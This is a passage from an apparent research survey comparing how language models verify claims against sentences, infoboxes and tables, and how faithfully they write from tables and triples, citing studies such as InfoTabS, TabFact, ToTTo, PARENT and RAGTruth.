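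The readings look somewhat like table cells. A line such as "12:38: 0.38" could be a row in a two-column table without headers, or an infobox field with a time as its key. The task also resembles looking up a single cell, because the readings change slowly and the last one is nearly always enough to answer the question. But the summary uses phrases like "a low level" where the series gives an exact figure. Since sentences in FEVER often contain exact figures and many table cells contain names, the experiment compares numbers with vague descriptions more than it compares cells with sentences. Qwen3's preference might disappear if the summary quoted the readings.

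Other experiments come closer in some respects. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests conflicts between database triples and text. In one setting, Mistral Large's F1 fell by 31 points when the triples caused the conflict and by 23 when the text did. In another, it fell by 10 and 30 points respectively, though from different starting scores, so neither form was consistently more misleading. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presents conflicting facts in small tables of fields and values, but it varies who supplied the facts, such as a civil registry or social media users, and not their form.

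A direct test would show a model a sentence that gives Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and a table cell that gives it as 10. It would then swap the two figures and show each version with the sentence first and with the cell first. If the model kept choosing the figure in the cell, the form of the evidence would be the most likely reason.

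## Experiments that train on one evidence type and test on another

A model trained on sentence evidence does noticeably worse when the evidence is an infobox. The experiments that show this also changed the claims and the subject matter, and those changes account for part of the loss. Nobody appears to have published the reverse test, in which a model trained on tables or infoboxes checks claims against sentences.

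Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test by giving InfoTabS to models trained on sentence NLI. *UNIFIEDSKG* (2022), which puts 21 tasks on tables, databases and similar sources into one format, includes a looser test on TabFact. *Volta at SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Gautam, Gupta and Shrivastava, 2021) transferred a model from Wikipedia tables to scientific ones. *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tables and tested them on infoboxes, with opposite results.

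| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score when trained on the target | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Sentences (MultiNLI) | Infoboxes (InfoTabS) | 53.8% | 74.9% | Claims, subjects, length of evidence |
| *UNIFIEDSKG* | Mostly text tasks | Tables (TabFact) | 52.5% | 85.5% | Claims, subjects, the task itself |
| Gautam and colleagues | Wikipedia tables (TabFact) | Scientific tables (SEM-TAB-FACTS) | 73.8 (F1) | 68.7 (F1) | Claims, subjects, labels, headers (evidence type stayed the same) |
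| Yang and colleagues | Tables (TabFact and table questions) | Infoboxes (InfoTabS) | 88.8% or 83.7% | Not tested | Claims, possibly labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Tables (TabFact and table questions) | FEVEROUS | 76.0% or 76.2% | Not tested | Claims, labelling rules |
| Deng and colleagues | Tables (TabFact and table questions) | Infoboxes (InfoTabS) | 27.7% | Not tested | Claims, probably labels |
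| None known | Tables or infoboxes | Sentences | – | – | – |
| None known | Infoboxes | Tables | – | – | – |

Yang and colleagues have two scores per test because they trained their model in two ways. None of these experiments changed only the evidence type.

### From sentences to infoboxes and tables

Gupta and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa-large on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and another on MultiNLI, whose premises come from several kinds of text. The first scored 93% on SNLI's test set, and the second scored 89% on MultiNLI's. The researchers then tested both on InfoTabS, using their fixed template to turn each infobox into sentences.

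| Training data | Standard | Reworded | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 53.6% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| MultiNLI | 53.8% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| InfoTabS, claims alone | 60.5% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| InfoTabS, claims and infoboxes | 74.9% | 65.6% | 64.9% |

On the standard set, the MultiNLI model scores 21 points below the model trained on infoboxes, and also below the claim-only model. But models trained on InfoTabS have learned its wording cues, which the MultiNLI model was not trained on. On the reworded set, where those cues often point to the wrong label, the gap shrinks to 10 points. The MultiNLI model's actual disadvantage at reading infoboxes is therefore probably between 10 and 21 points.

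The template also removed much of the difference in form, because it turned bare fields like "Born: 14 March 1879" into clumsy sentences before the MultiNLI model received them. The model's errors may have come from the content instead. InfoTabS claims need common sense or world knowledge about twice as often as MultiNLI's, and a whole infobox is much longer than a typical MultiNLI premise. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the score fell to 44.7% when the researchers supplied only the sentence closest to the claim. That sentence may often have been the wrong one, or only part of the evidence.

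Changing the dataset can lower scores by that much even when the evidence type stays the same. On FEVER, a classifier trained on a general NLI corpus scored more than 40 points below one of the same design trained on FEVER, though that design was older and weaker than RoBERTa.

The closest test for ordinary tables is of T0, a version of the language model T5 trained further on many tasks, most of them in plain text. *UNIFIEDSKG* reports that T0 scored 52.5%, barely better than guessing, on TabFact without training on the dataset. The low score may reflect trouble understanding the task as much as trouble understanding the tables. GPT-3 and Codex, two much larger models, also scored about 50% after seeing a few examples. More recent models do far better without special training on tables. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 72% in one study and 83% in another.

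### Training on sentences before infoboxes or tables

Training on sentences is more useful as a step before training on infoboxes. Neeraja and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI's 433,000 sentence pairs and then on InfoTabS. Adding the MultiNLI step raised accuracy from 74.9% to 78.4% on the standard test set, from 65.6% to 71.7% on the reworded set and from 64.9% to 67.6% on new topics.

They argue that infoboxes have few connecting words, so a model trained only on them has few examples of words like "before", "after" and "not" to learn from. The results fit this explanation, because the largest gain was on the reworded set, where changing "over" to "under" can reverse the verdict. Training on MultiNLI also helped when they presented the infobox as a list of keys and values, so the benefit did not depend on making infoboxes look like sentences. However, MultiNLI has about 26 times as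 many examples as InfoTabS's training set, so some of the gain may come from more NLI training in general. The same amount of additional infobox data might have helped more.

Shankarampeta and colleagues tried a wider mix of sentence data that included FEVER. These are the scores for their fill-in-the-blank model, with infoboxes cut to eight fields:

| Training before InfoTabS | Standard | Reworded | New topics |
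|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 69.4% | 68.1% |
| MultiNLI | 78.2% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 79.0% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

ANLI is a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. The full mix raised scores by 1 to 2 points, while MultiNLI alone made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the fill-in-the-blank format already gave the model some of what Neeraja and colleagues' model learned from MultiNLI.

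The mix also raised accuracy on negated claims from 58.1% to 64.8%, but accuracy on claims with changed numbers stayed at 57.8%. This suggests that the model learned more about language than about numbers from the sentence data. Part of the gain on negation may come from a shortcut, though, because negating a supported claim makes it refuted, and a model trained on FEVER has already learned to associate "did not" with "refuted".

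Training on sentences also seems to help models with tables. *UNIFIEDSKG* reports that T0, which had additional training on text tasks, scored 85.5% after training on TabFact, compared with 84.0% for T5, which lacked that additional training. Text-only reasoning examples also improved a small model's score on CoverBench, which includes tables.

*UNIFIEDSKG* tests whether language models, which learn mostly from prose, make better use of what they know when tables are rewritten as sentences. For about 1,000 TabFact claims, hand-written templates turned each table row into a sentence. The model scored 58.6% with the sentences and 58.8% with the ordinary linearised tables. The same change improved accuracy on a set of table questions by 4 points, so the effect of the format depends on the task.

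### Practice statements made from tables

Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, gave a model practice on the target evidence type instead. They generated millions of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables and trained TAPAS on them before training it on TabFact. Their example is a table of golfers, shown here without two of its columns:

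| Player | Country | Earnings | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Norman | Australia | 1,654,959 | 3 |
| Billy Mayfair | United States | 1,543,192 | 2 |
| Lee Janzen | United States | 1,378,966 | 3 |
| Corey Pavin | United States | 1,340,079 | 2 |
| Steve Elkington | Australia | 1,254,352 | 2 |

They made two kinds of statement. For a counterfactual statement, a program finds a sentence on Wikipedia that mentions something in the table, such as one saying that Greg Norman is Australian. It then replaces Norman with another name from the same column, such as Billy Mayfair, which makes the sentence false. It avoids Steve Elkington, because his row also has "Australia" and the sentence would still be true.

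This check works only if the sentence mentions a second item from the same row, and most sentences don't. In a sample of 100, the table refuted 82% of the altered statements that had a second item and 22% of those without one. Even so, including the less reliable statements improved the model's accuracy on TabFact.

The program creates synthetic statements by combining operations such as filtering, adding and comparing. For example, "The sum of Earnings when Country is Australia is 2,909,311" is true because Norman's and Elkington's earnings add up to that amount. These statements read awkwardly, but they give the model practice with calculations that are rarely explicit in ordinary sentences.

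| Practice before training on TabFact | TabFact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond TAPAS's usual pretraining | 69.9% |
| SQA, a set of questions about tables | 74.6% |
| Counterfactual statements | 75.2% |
| Synthetic statements | 77.9% |
| Both kinds of statement | 78.5% |

A larger version of the model reached 81.0% when trained on both kinds of data. Training the smaller version on both reduced errors by 39% on claims about the largest or smallest value and by 31% on negated claims.

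After training on both counterfactual and synthetic statements but not on TabFact, the best model scored 63.8%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Eisenschlos and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the counterfactual statements, although the synthetic ones helped more once the model had also trained on TabFact. The counterfactual statements probably helped more at first because they come from real sentences and so resemble the claims people write. Once the model had learned from TabFact how such claims are worded, the synthetic statements were probably more useful because they gave it practice with calculation.

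The practice statements and the final test both use Wikipedia tables, so the evidence type did not change. The gain of nearly 9 points is much larger than the 1.5 points T0 gained on TabFact from training on text, but T0 started from a much higher score and had less room to improve.

### From Wikipedia tables to other tables

Changing the kind of table can also affect performance. Gautam and colleagues started from a version of TAPAS that had already practised on those generated statements. They tested it on the scientific tables in SEM-TAB-FACTS after three kinds of training:

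| Training data | F1, supported and refuted claims | F1, all claims |
|---|---|---|
| SEM-TAB-FACTS | 68.7 | 62.0 |
| TabFact | 73.8 | 59.3 |
| TabFact, then SEM-TAB-FACTS | 73.9 | 67.0 |

On supported and refuted claims, the model trained only on Wikipedia tables (TabFact) beat the one trained on scientific tables (SEM-TAB-FACTS). It had far more training data, since TabFact has about 92,000 training claims and the hand-written part of SEM-TAB-FACTS has 4,506. It also had a scoring advantage, because models lose points for answering "unknown" to a supported or refuted claim, and this model had only two labels and couldn't answer "unknown". It therefore got every unknown claim wrong and had the lowest score when all claims were counted.

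Gautam and colleagues paired each claim with a randomly chosen table to get unknown claims for training. The model trained on both datasets still reached an F1 of only 51 on unknown claims. Random pairs may be too easy, as they were for FEVER.

Multi-level headers in many scientific tables are another obstacle. In a table of exam entries, for example, "English Language" spans two columns headed "Frequency" and "Percent". Gautam and colleagues merged such headers into one row, producing "English Language Frequency" and "English Language Percent". This raised the score of the model trained on TabFact by 2.8 points, but the score of the one trained on SEM-TAB-FACTS by only 0.7. An unfamiliar table layout can therefore lower a model's score even when the evidence type stays the same.

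*UNIFIEDSKG* reports that T5-large scored 81.4% on TabFact's development set after training on TabFact alone. Training first on WikiSQL, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, raised the score to 82.8%, while training first on Spider, where the model has to write database queries, lowered it to 80.4%. The difference may be because WikiSQL's tables come from Wikipedia, like TabFact's, but it may also be because writing queries is a very different task from checking claims.

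Yang and colleagues used PubHealthTab to test transfer to health tables. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% on it before training on Wikipedia tables and other table data, and 84.6% or 88.0% afterwards, depending on the training method. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) describes PubHealthTab's tables as noisy, complex and taken from many websites, and lists only 180 test claims. If Yang and colleagues used the same test set, the improvement after training is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

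### From tables to infoboxes and FEVEROUS

Yang and colleagues trained models on TabFact and three sets of questions about tables. They trained one version of each model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, using only reasoning that led to the right answer.

They trained another version by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. It writes 16 responses to each claim or question, and each receives a reward. For a claim, this is mainly 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The training then compares each reward Rᵢ with the others in the group:

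Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 verdicts are right, each right one gets an Aᵢ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. No one has to write out the reasoning for the model.

| Model and training | TabFact | InfoTabS | PubHealthTab | FEVEROUS |
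|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 72.2% | 78.6% | 70.7% | 74.6% |
| Worked reasoning | 89.9% | 88.8% | 84.6% | 76.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 74.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Worked reasoning | 91.1% | 89.8% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 87.9% | 91.6% | 80.2% |

Training on tables improved both models on infoboxes by 4 to 10 points. A model that read tables as images showed a similar improvement on InfoTabS. The gain from worked reasoning may come partly from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90.4% on InfoTabS and could have passed on general reasoning habits as well as skill with tables.

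The gain on FEVEROUS was only 1 to 2 points. FEVEROUS claims often need sentences as well as cells, which might limit the benefit of training on tables. Most of its table claims also require copying a value rather than calculating one, so training on TabFact's harder calculations may not help much. The single score doesn't show which explanation is right.

With much the same training data, Deng and colleagues got the opposite result on infoboxes. They trained Mistral-7B on TabFact and two of the same three question sets. Its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 86.8% on TabFact but fell from 42.8% to 27.7% on InfoTabS.

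The drop probably comes more from how the model answers than from trouble reading infoboxes. TabFact never requires an NEI verdict, but a third of InfoTabS claims have that label. A model that judged every other claim correctly but never answered NEI would score about 67% on the full dataset. Never answering NEI therefore can't account for a score as low as 27.7%, but giving answers in the wrong form could. Another version of Mistral, trained on different table data, scored 11.9% on TabFact, where guessing gets 50%. A score that low is hardly possible unless many of the answers are not valid verdicts.

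Yang and colleagues may have avoided this problem by leaving out NEI claims, as other researchers have done with InfoTabS. Their reward for claims covers only the labels "entailed" and "refuted". Their models also learned to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict in a fixed format, which may have made the verdicts easier to score.

A model can improve after training on tables without getting better at reading them. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) compares two models built from the same version of Llama, one trained on tables and the other on general instructions. General instruction training accounted for about two-thirds of the table-trained model's gain at classifying rows of data. This result may not apply to fact-checking, which is a different task, or to the work of Yang and colleagues, who started with models that already followed instructions.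 Still, a transfer study needs a comparison model with the same amount of training on something other than tables.

### When training on tables does harm

In *Reasoning-Table*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared more training methods, again with Qwen2.5-7B. For TabFact and FEVEROUS, they trained and tested on the same dataset. They tested on AIT-QA (questions about airline tables) and TableBench (a mix of table tasks) with models trained on seven other sets of table questions.

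| Training method | TabFact | FEVEROUS | AIT-QA (unseen) | TableBench (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8% | 63.6% | 86.2% | 51.2% |
| Answers only | 88.2% | 86.8% | 61.9% | 32.1% |
| Worked reasoning | 90.2% | 79.5% | 62.3% | 51.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 58.3% |
| Worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.8% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 60.7% |

Training on answers alone lowered the model's score by 24 points on AIT-QA and 19 on TableBench, even though the evidence was still tables. Reinforcement learning raised both scores and made the model less dependent on layout. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of tables in a question set, accuracy fell by 6 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 15 for the model trained on worked reasoning.

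They conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training on recorded answers or reasoning. The unseen datasets they test on don't include InfoTabS or FEVEROUS, so the results don't show whether this holds across evidence types. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on worked reasoning transferred better to infoboxes with both models, while reinforcement learning transferred better to health tables. Reinforcement learning wasn't always better on familiar data either, since training on answers alone did slightly better on FEVEROUS.

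Training on FEVEROUS raised Qwen's score there by up to 23 points, far more than the 1 or 2 points that Yang and colleagues got from training on other tables. This difference doesn't reliably measure the effect of changing evidence type, because the two studies had different starting points. Before any training, the same Qwen model scored 63.6% on FEVEROUS in one study and 74.6% in the other. The study with the lower FEVEROUS score had the higher TabFact score, 82.8% compared with 72.2%. Differences in prompts, scoring or the choice of claims can evidently change a score by 10 points, so transfer losses have to be measured within a single study.

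There is less evidence on text tasks. Deng and colleagues also tested their table-trained models on general reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, and conclude that proper tuning doesn't necessarily damage general abilities. The most relevant result is still from the NaturalQuestions experiment, where adding tables to the training barely changed how well a model used text. A model trained only on tables might do much worse on text.

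### Training on many kinds of evidence together

*UNIFIEDSKG* compares training T5 separately on each of its 21 tasks, which include TabFact and FEVEROUS, with training it jointly on all of them. It tests both fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and prefix-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a short set of numbers, the prefix, that steers how the model handles the input. For joint prefix-tuning, the researchers trained one prefix on all the tasks and then adapted a copy of it to each task.

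| How T5-base was trained | TabFact | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on one task | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all tasks together | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Prefix-tuned on one task | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| Prefix-tuned on all tasks, then on one | 77.9% | 78.0% |

Fine-tuning on all the tasks together lowered accuracy on TabFact by 5 points but raised it on FEVEROUS by nearly 2. Learning a shared prefix and then adapting it to each task improved accuracy on both. Joint prefix-tuning also raised the larger T5 model's accuracy by about 2 points on each dataset, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on one task. Training on varied evidence can therefore help, but a model may need further training on the task it will perform.

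These results don't show which evidence types helped each other. The 21 tasks include writing database queries, holding conversations and describing tables, and the researchers changed the whole mixture at once. The FEVEROUS test used only claims with at least one table and supplied the gold evidence, so it provides little evidence about claims that depend on sentences alone.

### An experiment that would isolate evidence type

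With facts that FactNet records in all three forms, researchers could train three copies of one model, each on a single form of evidence, and test every copy on all three. Each fact would get two claims, one with the right value and one with a wrong value. Researchers would then edit the value in all three forms of evidence to make a second version that reverses the verdicts:

| | Evidence gives 1879 | Evidence gives 1881 |
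|---|---|---|
| Claim: Einstein was born in 1879 | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Einstein was born in 1881 | Refuted | Supported |

This design applies the idea of FEVER's symmetric test set to training as well as testing. A model can't do better than chance by relying only on the claim's wording or a remembered birth date. For NEI claims, the researchers could supply the same form of evidence about a different fact about the same person, such as Einstein's date of death, which would be harder to dismiss than evidence about an unrelated person.

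The facts used for testing would be different from those used for training. If s(i, j) is the accuracy of a model trained on form i and tested on form j, the transfer loss is

loss(i → j) = s(j, j) − s(i, j).

Suppose the model trained on cells scores 90% on cells and the model trained on sentences scores 80% on cells. The loss from training on sentences and testing on cells is then 10 points. The claims, facts and labels are identical, so the two models differ only in the form of evidence they trained on. The loss from training on cells and testing on sentences could be quite different, so the untested combinations matter.

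Table cells and infobox fields need headers and page titles as context. Once a program has added these and turned everything into text, a field and a cell may look almost the same. The experiment should therefore compare the natural layouts with a version that rewrites every type of evidence as a plain sentence. If the transfer loss disappears in the rewritten version, the layout caused it.

Single units also don't test whether a model can find the right cell. A harder version could give the model facts about four physicists as a paragraph, as four infoboxes or as a table with four rows. Each format would contain the same facts, so a longer input would not contain more information. This version could also include questions that compare the physicists, such as which one was born first.

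Two further comparisons would help explain any loss. Testing the sentence-trained model on paraphrased sentences would show how much it loses from a change of wording alone. Testing the model before training would show what it could already do, which matters because current language models have probably seen many tables in pretraining. A fourth copy, trained on an equal mix of the three forms with the same total number of examples, would show whether variety prevents the loss.

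The test set would have to be fairly large. If two models are each about 85% accurate and p is that accuracy, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of test claims. With 10,000 claims, the margin is about 1 percentage point. This treats the two scores as independent, so testing every model on the same claims would usually make the comparison more precise. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two copies of a model can differ by a point or more even when they learn from the same data.

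## Training models to write from tables and to store facts from triples

A model can also write claims from an infobox or table instead of checking claims against one. To train such a model, researchers pair each infobox or table with a reference, a sentence for the model to imitate. If the reference contains facts that aren't in the infobox or table, training rewards the model for adding them, and the model may learn to add other unsupported facts.

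### WikiBio's references go beyond the infobox

WikiBio, a 2016 dataset, has about 583,000 training pairs, each matching the infobox of a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence. The sentence and the infobox often cover different facts because Wikipedia's editors didn't write the sentence to describe the infobox.

In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019), three workers judged whether each infobox in a sample supported everything in its sentence. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that the infobox did not support. This figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer (kappa was 0.30).

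One of the infoboxes, for Michael Dahlquist, gives his dates and places of birth and death and lists him as a drummer, but it doesn't mention a band. The reference says he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". A model can produce "Silkworm" only by remembering it or guessing. After many such examples, it may learn that a musician's biography should name a band, and make one up for the next musician.

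Dhingra and colleagues showed workers an infobox with two sentences and asked which sentence summarized it better. They told the workers to count unsupported facts against a sentence even if the facts were true. The workers preferred the best model's sentences to the reference sentences from Wikipedia.

### Scoring a sentence against both the reference and the infobox

Researchers usually score generated text with BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases it shares with the reference. With a reference like Dahlquist's, this can reward the wrong sentence. Dhingra and colleagues give three possible outputs, which are identical up to "was a drummer":

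| What follows "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first sentence is false, but it gets the highest BLEU score because it shares "in", "the" and "band" with the reference. The third is true and the most informative, but it gets the lowest ROUGE score. Dhingra and colleagues' metric, PARENT, ranks the three correctly by comparing each sentence with the infobox as well as the reference.

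PARENT combines precision and recall. In its simpler version, each phrase g has a weight w(g), the share of its words that appear anywhere in the infobox. For precision, a phrase in the output earns

- 1 if it also appears in the reference,
- w(g) if it doesn't.

On single words alone, the Grateful Dead ending scores 3 out of 6 because it shares three words with the reference. The Seattle ending scores 2 out of 3 because "Seattle" is in the reference and "Washington" is in the infobox. Without the infobox, it would score only 1 out of 3, and the false ending would score higher. The full metric does the same for phrases of up to four words and combines the results.

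Recall has two parts:

recall = (reference recall)^(1 − λ) × (infobox recall)^λ.

Reference recall measures how much of the reference the output covers, with each phrase weighted by w(g). "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so leaving it out doesn't lower recall, while "Seattle" has a weight of 1. Infobox recall is the share of each field that appears in the output in the same order, averaged over the fields. Dahlquist's "Born" field, "December 22, 1965 Seattle, Washington", has five words. The Seattle sentence includes all five, and the other two sentences include only the three that make up the date. The number λ sets the balance between the two kinds of recall and averaged 0.6 on WikiBio. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

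To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human comparisons and measured how well each metric's scores for whole systems correlated with people's preferences:

| Metric | Four different kinds of system | 13 settings of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEU, with infobox values as extra references | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy and coverage of facts extracted by another model | 0.75 | 0.76 |
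| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Because ROUGE's correlation is negative, a researcher who chose settings with it would tend to pick the worse ones. PARENT's advantage depends on the infobox. Its average correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.17 when Dhingra and colleagues removed the weights w(g), and to 0.33 when they removed infobox recall.

PARENT is much less reliable for single sentences. It agreed with people about which of two outputs was better only 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU. One reason may be that the simpler version checks whether a word is in the infobox but not which field it is in. Because Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, the false ending "from Skokie, Illinois" would get the same precision as "from Seattle, Washington". *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a later variant, PARENT-T, that ignores the reference and uses only the table.

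### ToTTo edits the sentence to fit the table

PARENT makes scoring fairer, but a model trained on WikiBio still learns from the same sentences. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changed the training data instead. A model receives a Wikipedia table with certain cells highlighted and writes one sentence about them. The dataset has 120,761 training examples, and the typical table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted.

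A program first paired tables with Wikipedia sentences that seemed to describe them, for example because the sentence contained three values from one row. Annotators then edited each sentence. One began as a statement that a German sprinter, after winning a national under-23 title, was selected to run at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay. The annotators' work went as follows:

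1. They highlighted the cells that supported part of the sentence, such as the year, the competition and the events.
2. They deleted whatever the table didn't support, including the national title.
3. They replaced "she" with the sprinter's name, Gabriele Becker, which is the title of the page.
4. They corrected the grammar, with a second group of annotators making the final check.

The edited sentence was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Deleting content that the tables didn't support shortened the average sentence from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. When three annotators worked on the same example, they highlighted exactly the same cells 74% of the time.

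Parikh and colleagues trained models built from BERT on these examples and had people judge 500 sentences from each model. A sentence counted as faithful only if the table or a reference supported everything in it. About half of the test tables had column headers that also appeared in the training data.

| Source of the sentence | All tables | Familiar headers | New headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 96.5% | 91.4% |
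| BERT, pretrained on books | 76.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 81.1% | 66.6% |

About a quarter of the models' sentences still contained something unsupported, even though nearly all the training sentences were faithful. Extra facts in the training sentences therefore can't be the only cause. The experiment doesn't show how much the editing helped, because it didn't include a model trained on the unedited sentences. WikiBio doesn't provide that comparison either, since ToTTo leaves out infoboxes to avoid overlap with WikiBio.

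Some of the errors reversed a fact. In the 1939 Currie Cup, a South African rugby competition, Western Province lost to Transvaal 17–6. One model wrote that Western Province won and added that this was the first Currie Cup. Other errors involved counting. The 1956 motorcycle Grand Prix season had six races, but the model wrote that it had eight.

Highlighting may contribute to the counting errors, because the best models received only the highlighted cells, their headers and the titles, and may not have had all the rows they needed to count. But giving the model the whole table lowered its overall PARENT score from 52.6 to 30.7. Models of that generation couldn't find the relevant cells in a long input, even when the cells were marked.

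Newer models still make some of these errors. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) tested ordinary language models on ToTTo alongside diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. In one example, every model correctly named the film *Kids in Love* but either invented the actress who played Evelyn or wrote text that didn't match the table.

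### Do models add more when they write from data than from prose?

ToTTo has no comparable task in which the model writes from prose. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared structured and prose sources more directly in *RAGTruth*. They collected 17,790 responses from six models on three tasks, and annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support. In the structured task, the model described a restaurant or bar from the review site Yelp. It was given a list of keys and values, such as whether the business has Wi-Fi, and up to three customer reviews.

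| Task | Source | Responses with unsupported or contradicted content, all six models | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a business | Keys and values, plus reviews | 68.6% | 28% |
| Answer a question | Three passages of text | 29.1% | 5% |
| Summarise the news | One article | 29.8% | 8% |

Length explains only part of the gap. The business descriptions were longer, but they also had about 0.9 marked passages per 100 words, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 on the other tasks.

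A labelling rule also contributed. Models often took an empty Wi-Fi field to mean that a business had no Wi-Fi. Niu and colleagues counted this as unsupported, because the data used "No" or "False" when a business lacked something. The rule is reasonable, but the problem rarely arises with prose, because an article, unlike an infobox with empty fields, doesn't list the things it has no information about.

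The gap between tasks also affects tests of hallucination detectors, programs that look for unsupported content. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting a detector's results separately for each task. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising business descriptions, which usually contain an error.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave the same three tasks to newer models. In place of annotators they used OpenAI's o3-mini, which received examples of human annotations for the same source. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful responses, was about 85% on each task. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists results for 46 models as of July 2025, including these:

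| Model | News summaries | Questions | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 11.3% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 21.3% | 5.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.7% | 13.7% | 81.3% |

The best models hallucinated about as often when describing businesses as when summarising news. The gap between tasks remained very large for the small models. Phi-4-mini made errors in 5% of its answers to questions but in 75% of its business descriptions. Each figure is based on 150 responses or slightly fewer, so differences of a few points mean little.

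Tamber and colleagues' choice of sources may understate the gap. They dropped any source on which none of the original six models had hallucinated. Most business descriptions contained an error, so this probably removed few businesses but many of the easier articles and questions. The rates for news and questions would probably be lower on a random sample.

By September 2026, large models added very little unsupported information when writing from triples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models sets of one to nine triples about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for a few natural sentences. A language model checked the outputs and found unsupported information in less than 1% of those from models with over 100 billion parameters, between 1% and 2.5% of those from medium-sized models, and between 4%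 and 13% of those from the smallest. Faithfulness generally fell as the number of triples rose.

Some of the triples were deliberately false. One gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value. Such corrections were rare, so false triples lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5. The drop was 0.18 when a different judge model scored the outputs, but that model's scores agreed less well with those of human annotators.

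Kochelka and colleagues didn't include prose sources, so we can't tell from their rates whether triples are harder to write from than prose. Triples are also simpler than Yelp's data, because each one states a complete fact and none is empty. In a 2024 comparison on other tasks, cited in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models were about 40% more accurate, in relative terms, when factual data was in tables rather than natural text. The high error rates in *RAGTruth* may therefore have come more from empty fields, and from having to cover many details at once, than from the key-value format itself.

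### Storing facts from triples or from sentences

In all of these tasks, the model's input includes the evidence. A model can also answer from facts stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *SKILL* (Moiseev, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model stores facts better from triples or from sentences.

They continued training T5 on either 35.7 million Wikidata triples or KELM, a collection of 15.6 million sentences that another model had generated from the same triples. In both cases, T5 had to fill in a missing name or value. For example, when trained on triples, it received "Pulp Fiction, award received" and had to supply "Palme d'Or". The KELM version of this fact was a sentence saying that Quentin Tarantino won an award in 1994 for *Pulp Fiction*, with the award's name removed.

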